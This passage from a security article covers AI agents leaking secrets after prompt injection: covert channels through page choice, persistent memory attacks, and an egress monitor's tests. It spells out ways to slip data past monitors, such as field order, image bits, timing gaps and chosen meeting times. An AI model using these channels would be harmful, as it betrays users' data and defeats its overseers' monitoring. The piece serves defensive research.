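| Only which pages the agent opened | 15 | 4 | Impossible | 17 |

Storing pages hardly slows the theft of a single secret, but it limits how much the agent can send in total. With 36 pages, the agent can send at most log₂ 36! ≈ 138 bits before it runs out of pages, or 36 bits if the order is lost. With 1,000 pages and a known order, the limit is about 8,500 bits, enough for 71 keys. An attacker can raise the limit by preparing more pages.

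These measures would also have failed against the attacks above. Each of ZombieAgent's numbered addresses identifies both a character and its position, so an agent can send ten characters without visiting any page twice, and the requests can arrive in any order. In Paul's attack, every page on the path was new. The random number in CamoLeak also made each address new.

A limit on visits is more effective. With five visits and 1,000 pages, the agent can send just under 50 bits, and the key's other 70 bits are far too many to guess. The same limit doesn't protect the phone number, which needs only four visits. Even with 36 pages, five visits carry about 26 bits, which leaves the attacker about 165 possible numbers to try. A limit that protects keys may therefore be much too loose for personal data, which usually contains fewer bits. Anthropic lets developers limit web_fetch with the `max_uses`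 setting, but there was no default limit in mid-2026.

The limit also has to apply across sessions. An attacker with 1,000 pages can get the whole key in three sessions of five visits each if the agent continues where it stopped. Radware showed that this is realistic with a version of ZombieAgent that began with a shared file. The researchers had ChatGPT store instructions in its long-term memory, and it then leaked data before answering each later message, even in new chats.

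All these figures assume that the agent makes no mistakes. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) measured how reliably websites can read private information from an agent's behaviour, using six kinds of signal. The agent's choice among several pages worked best, revealing the correct information 93.8% of the time, with 3.6% of bits wrong and only one request per question. Asking the agent to either make a request or skip it was right 89.6% of the time but took more requests. An attacker can handle error rates this low by asking twice or adding a check digit.

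The study also points to a kind of leak that can happen without anyone instructing the agent to steal data. Suppose a pharmacy's website has separate pages for diabetes, pregnancy and depression, and an agent that knows its user's diagnosis opens the relevant one. That choice helps the user but also reveals the diagnosis to the pharmacy. A rule that allows only public addresses can't prevent this, because all the pages are public and the task requires choosing between them. The agent could open every page, which takes more requests, or a copy of the agent without the private data could do the browsing, which makes the results less relevant.

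### Rewriting what the agent sends

Restricting destinations doesn't help when the agent has to write a new email or chat message to someone outside. A defender can instead alter the message to destroy data hidden in it. The defender doesn't need to detect the data first, so this can work even when the data is encoded in the wording in a way no detector could find.

The egress monitor that Metere described in May 2026 is built on this idea. It assumes that the attacker controls what the agent writes and when, but not the computer that runs the monitor. An outgoing text passes through ten stages, which do roughly the following:

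1. **Normalise the characters and fields.** The monitor deletes invisible characters, replaces lookalike letters (such as a Cyrillic "о" in an English word) and puts the fields of structured data into a fixed order.
2. **Look for secrets.** It blocks known credential formats and data that carries a "sensitive" mark. It also estimates how many bits any random-looking text could hold, and flags messages that repeat an earlier one with small cosmetic changes.
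3. **Remove visible variation.** It reduces repeated spaces and punctuation marks to a standard form.
4. **Standardise the wording.** It replaces each known synonym with one standard word, and does the same for contractions and for active and passive sentences. Alternatively, a language model rephrases the whole text.
5. **Control the timing.** It adds a random delay or releases messages at fixed intervals, and limits how many the agent can send.

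Field order shows why the first step matters. A record with ten named fields means the same thing in any order. There are 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, so the agent can hide almost 22 bits in each record without changing the contents. Six records are enough to hide a 120-bit key. Once the monitor sorts the fields alphabetically, their order can no longer carry hidden data.

Each destination has a budget of bits, and the monitor subtracts the second step's bit estimates from it. The budget refills over time, and when it is empty the monitor delays or cancels further suspicious messages. If the budget holds 100 bits and refills at 10 bits an hour, an agent that sends a random-looking key in pieces could get 120 bits out in two hours and 340 bits in the first day. To protect a key that stays valid for a year, the company would have to set the refill rate close to zero or replace the key more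 often. As with the running totals for split keys, an attacker who can send to several destinations can use the budget of each one.

Images and audio have far more room for hidden data than text. An image stores each pixel's red, green and blue values as numbers from 0 to 255. Changing the last binary digit of one of these numbers makes no visible difference, so data can be hidden there. The monitoring system rounds the numbers to 64 levels, which destroys anything hidden in the last two binary digits. It also sorts batches of images by a fingerprint of their contents, so that their order can't carry a message, and removes sounds that people can't hear.

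In Metere's scheme, trusted tools such as a charting program sign the files they produce. The monitor lets files with a valid signature through unaltered, and treats all others as suspect and alters them. Metere relies on signatures because he considers it hopeless in general to distinguish real music or speech from data turned into audible tones. But a signature shows only which tool made a file, not where its contents came from. If an agent used an uncompromised charting program to draw bars whose heights encoded a key, the chart would apparently get a valid signature.

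### Fifteen codes and a score of zero

To test the monitor, Metere wrote 15 encoders, programs that hide random bits in text, timing, images or sound, with a matching decoder for each. He ran the disguised message through the monitor and had the decoder read what was left. His measure of the remaining leak is the mutual information between the hidden bit X and the recovered bit Y:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ ( p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) )

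The sum runs over the four combinations of hidden and recovered bits. If both values of the hidden bit are equally likely, the result is one bit when the decoder is always right, and about 0.53 bits when it is right 90% of the time for each value. If Y doesn't depend on X, the result is zero. Small samples tend to make the estimate slightly too high, so Metere subtracts a standard correction.

He tested the text encoders under two settings, with 20 trials for each combination. The default setting enforces only the changes he considers harmless and records what the other stages would have done. The full setting enforces everything.

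| Where the bits were hidden | Leak removed, default setting | Leak removed, full setting |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters, lookalike letters, text-direction marks | 100% | 100% |
| Order of fields | 100% | 100% |
| Number of spaces or punctuation marks | 0% | 100% |
| Choice of synonyms | 0% | 100% |
| Base64 | 0% | 100% |
| Time between messages | Not tested | 100% |

Metere reports an average of 60.2% over eleven channels for the default setting, but his results list only nine channels for this setting, and their average is 55.6%. The monitor flagged every attempt it let through, so an operator who read the log could have found them. Without a test on ordinary messages, though, we can't know how many false alarms the log would also contain.

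Full enforcement cut leakage to zero for 14 of the 15 encoders. The exception hides data in the average brightness of an image. A monitor can't remove that data without making dark and bright pictures look alike, so Metere's monitor rounds the brightness to eight levels. This still lets through up to three bits per image, so forty images would be enough to leak the key.

Metere works for Enclawed, the company behind the system, and wrote both the defences and the attacks. That doesn't make the results wrong, and publishing working encoders with a common measure is useful because others can add their own. But a score of zero means only that one decoder recovered nothing. Another decoder, or a code designed to get past the monitor, could get more data out, so the measured leak is a minimum.

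In the image test, the score for this kind of hiding is zero even though an attacker could still hide a lot of data in a picture. Metere first rounded color values to 128 levels, which stopped an encoder that used the last bit of each value but not one that used the bit before it. Rounding to 64 levels stopped both. He acknowledges that an attacker who used the next bit up would recover everything, and says he accepted this because stronger rounding alters the picture more. In a test image of 128 × 128 pixels, one bit in the blue value of each pixel makes 16,384 bits, or 136 keys. None of the 15 encoders uses that bit, which is why the score is zero.

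The timing result has a similar gap. Rounding the sending times left about a fifth of the leak, so if each pause originally carried one bit, the key would still get out in about 600 messages. Releasing messages at fixed intervals brought the measured leak to zero, but Metere's encoder sent messages quickly enough to fill every interval. A slower agent could signal one bit per interval by either sending a message or leaving the interval empty. With ten-second intervals, sending the key would take 20 minutes. Dummy messages in the empty intervals would prevent this, but Metere leaves them off by default because they are intrusive.

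The scrambler in the synonym test follows fixed rules, so it can remove only the variations somebody has listed. A language model that rephrases the text should remove many more, including unusual phrasing and the order of clauses. Metere left this method out of the measurements because its output varies from run to run, so there is no evidence of how much it removes.

Even perfect rephrasing would leave data encoded in an email's meaning, because it has to preserve that meaning. Suppose an agent arranges meetings and proposes one of 32 free times in each email. Each choice can carry 5 bits, so 24 emails can carry the key, however thoroughly the monitor rewrites the rest of the text. A price, a recommended hotel or the answer to a yes-or-no question can carry data in the same way. Lampson's bill is another example of this channel, and his remedy applies here too. The harness or the user has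 to set the contents by a rule that the agent doesn't control, such as always offering the earliest free time.

### What the restrictions cost

The most obvious drawback of these restrictions is that they make the agent less useful. Lockdown Mode disables ChatGPT's deep research, agent mode and file downloads for analysis. Search results may be out of date or missing. On personal accounts, the shopping agents and financial features stop working too. OpenAI says that most people don't need the mode and lets users turn it off for a single chat, so an attacker would only have to wait for a chat in which the user has done so. Anthropic's fix to web_fetch limits the agent less, but an agent that can't follow a link to the second page of an article has to find that page by searching.

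Altering text can also damage it, and in some languages even the changes that Metere considers harmless do so. Removing invisible characters would misspell Persian words that need one between letters, and replacing every lookalike letter would corrupt Russian text. Reducing repeated spaces can break a Python program, where indentation matters, and rephrasing would be unacceptable for a contract or a quotation. Metere recommends that companies watch what the stricter stages would do before enforcing them, because full enforcement would rewrite or block some legitimate code, tables and attachments, though he didn't measure how many.

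Rephrasing by a model costs money and adds delay, and the text may contain instructions that mislead the model. If the model is unavailable, the monitor lets the message through without rephrasing it. Fixed intervals between messages can add even more delay. Releasing connections one at a time, ten seconds apart, would add up to about 15 minutes to an average run in Li and colleagues' recordings, which has about 89 connections.

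Isolation can also make monitoring harder. Companies that tried Claude Cowork asked Anthropic why their security software couldn't inspect what the agent was doing. The virtual machine that contained the agent also kept the security software out. Anthropic now lets administrators export a log afterwards, but admits this is not the same as live monitoring.

Users still have to decide the cases that the rules don't settle. OpenAI argues against strict domain lists partly because frequent warnings can train people to click through without thinking. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), when ChatGPT encounters a suspicious URL, it either shows the user the information it would send and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and has the agent try another way. A user can recognize a home address written in plain text, but if the agent has encoded it,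 the user sees a string of characters much like those in many ordinary links.

Blocking without asking may therefore be better for most users, and it can also mean fewer prompts. When Anthropic put Claude Code in a sandbox with no network access by default, permission prompts fell by 84% because the agent could work freely inside it. Losing those prompts removed little protection, since users had been approving nearly all of them. But under OpenAI's rule, neither warnings nor blocks will stop an agent from leaking data through its choice of pages, because every address is already public and ChatGPT opens it without asking.
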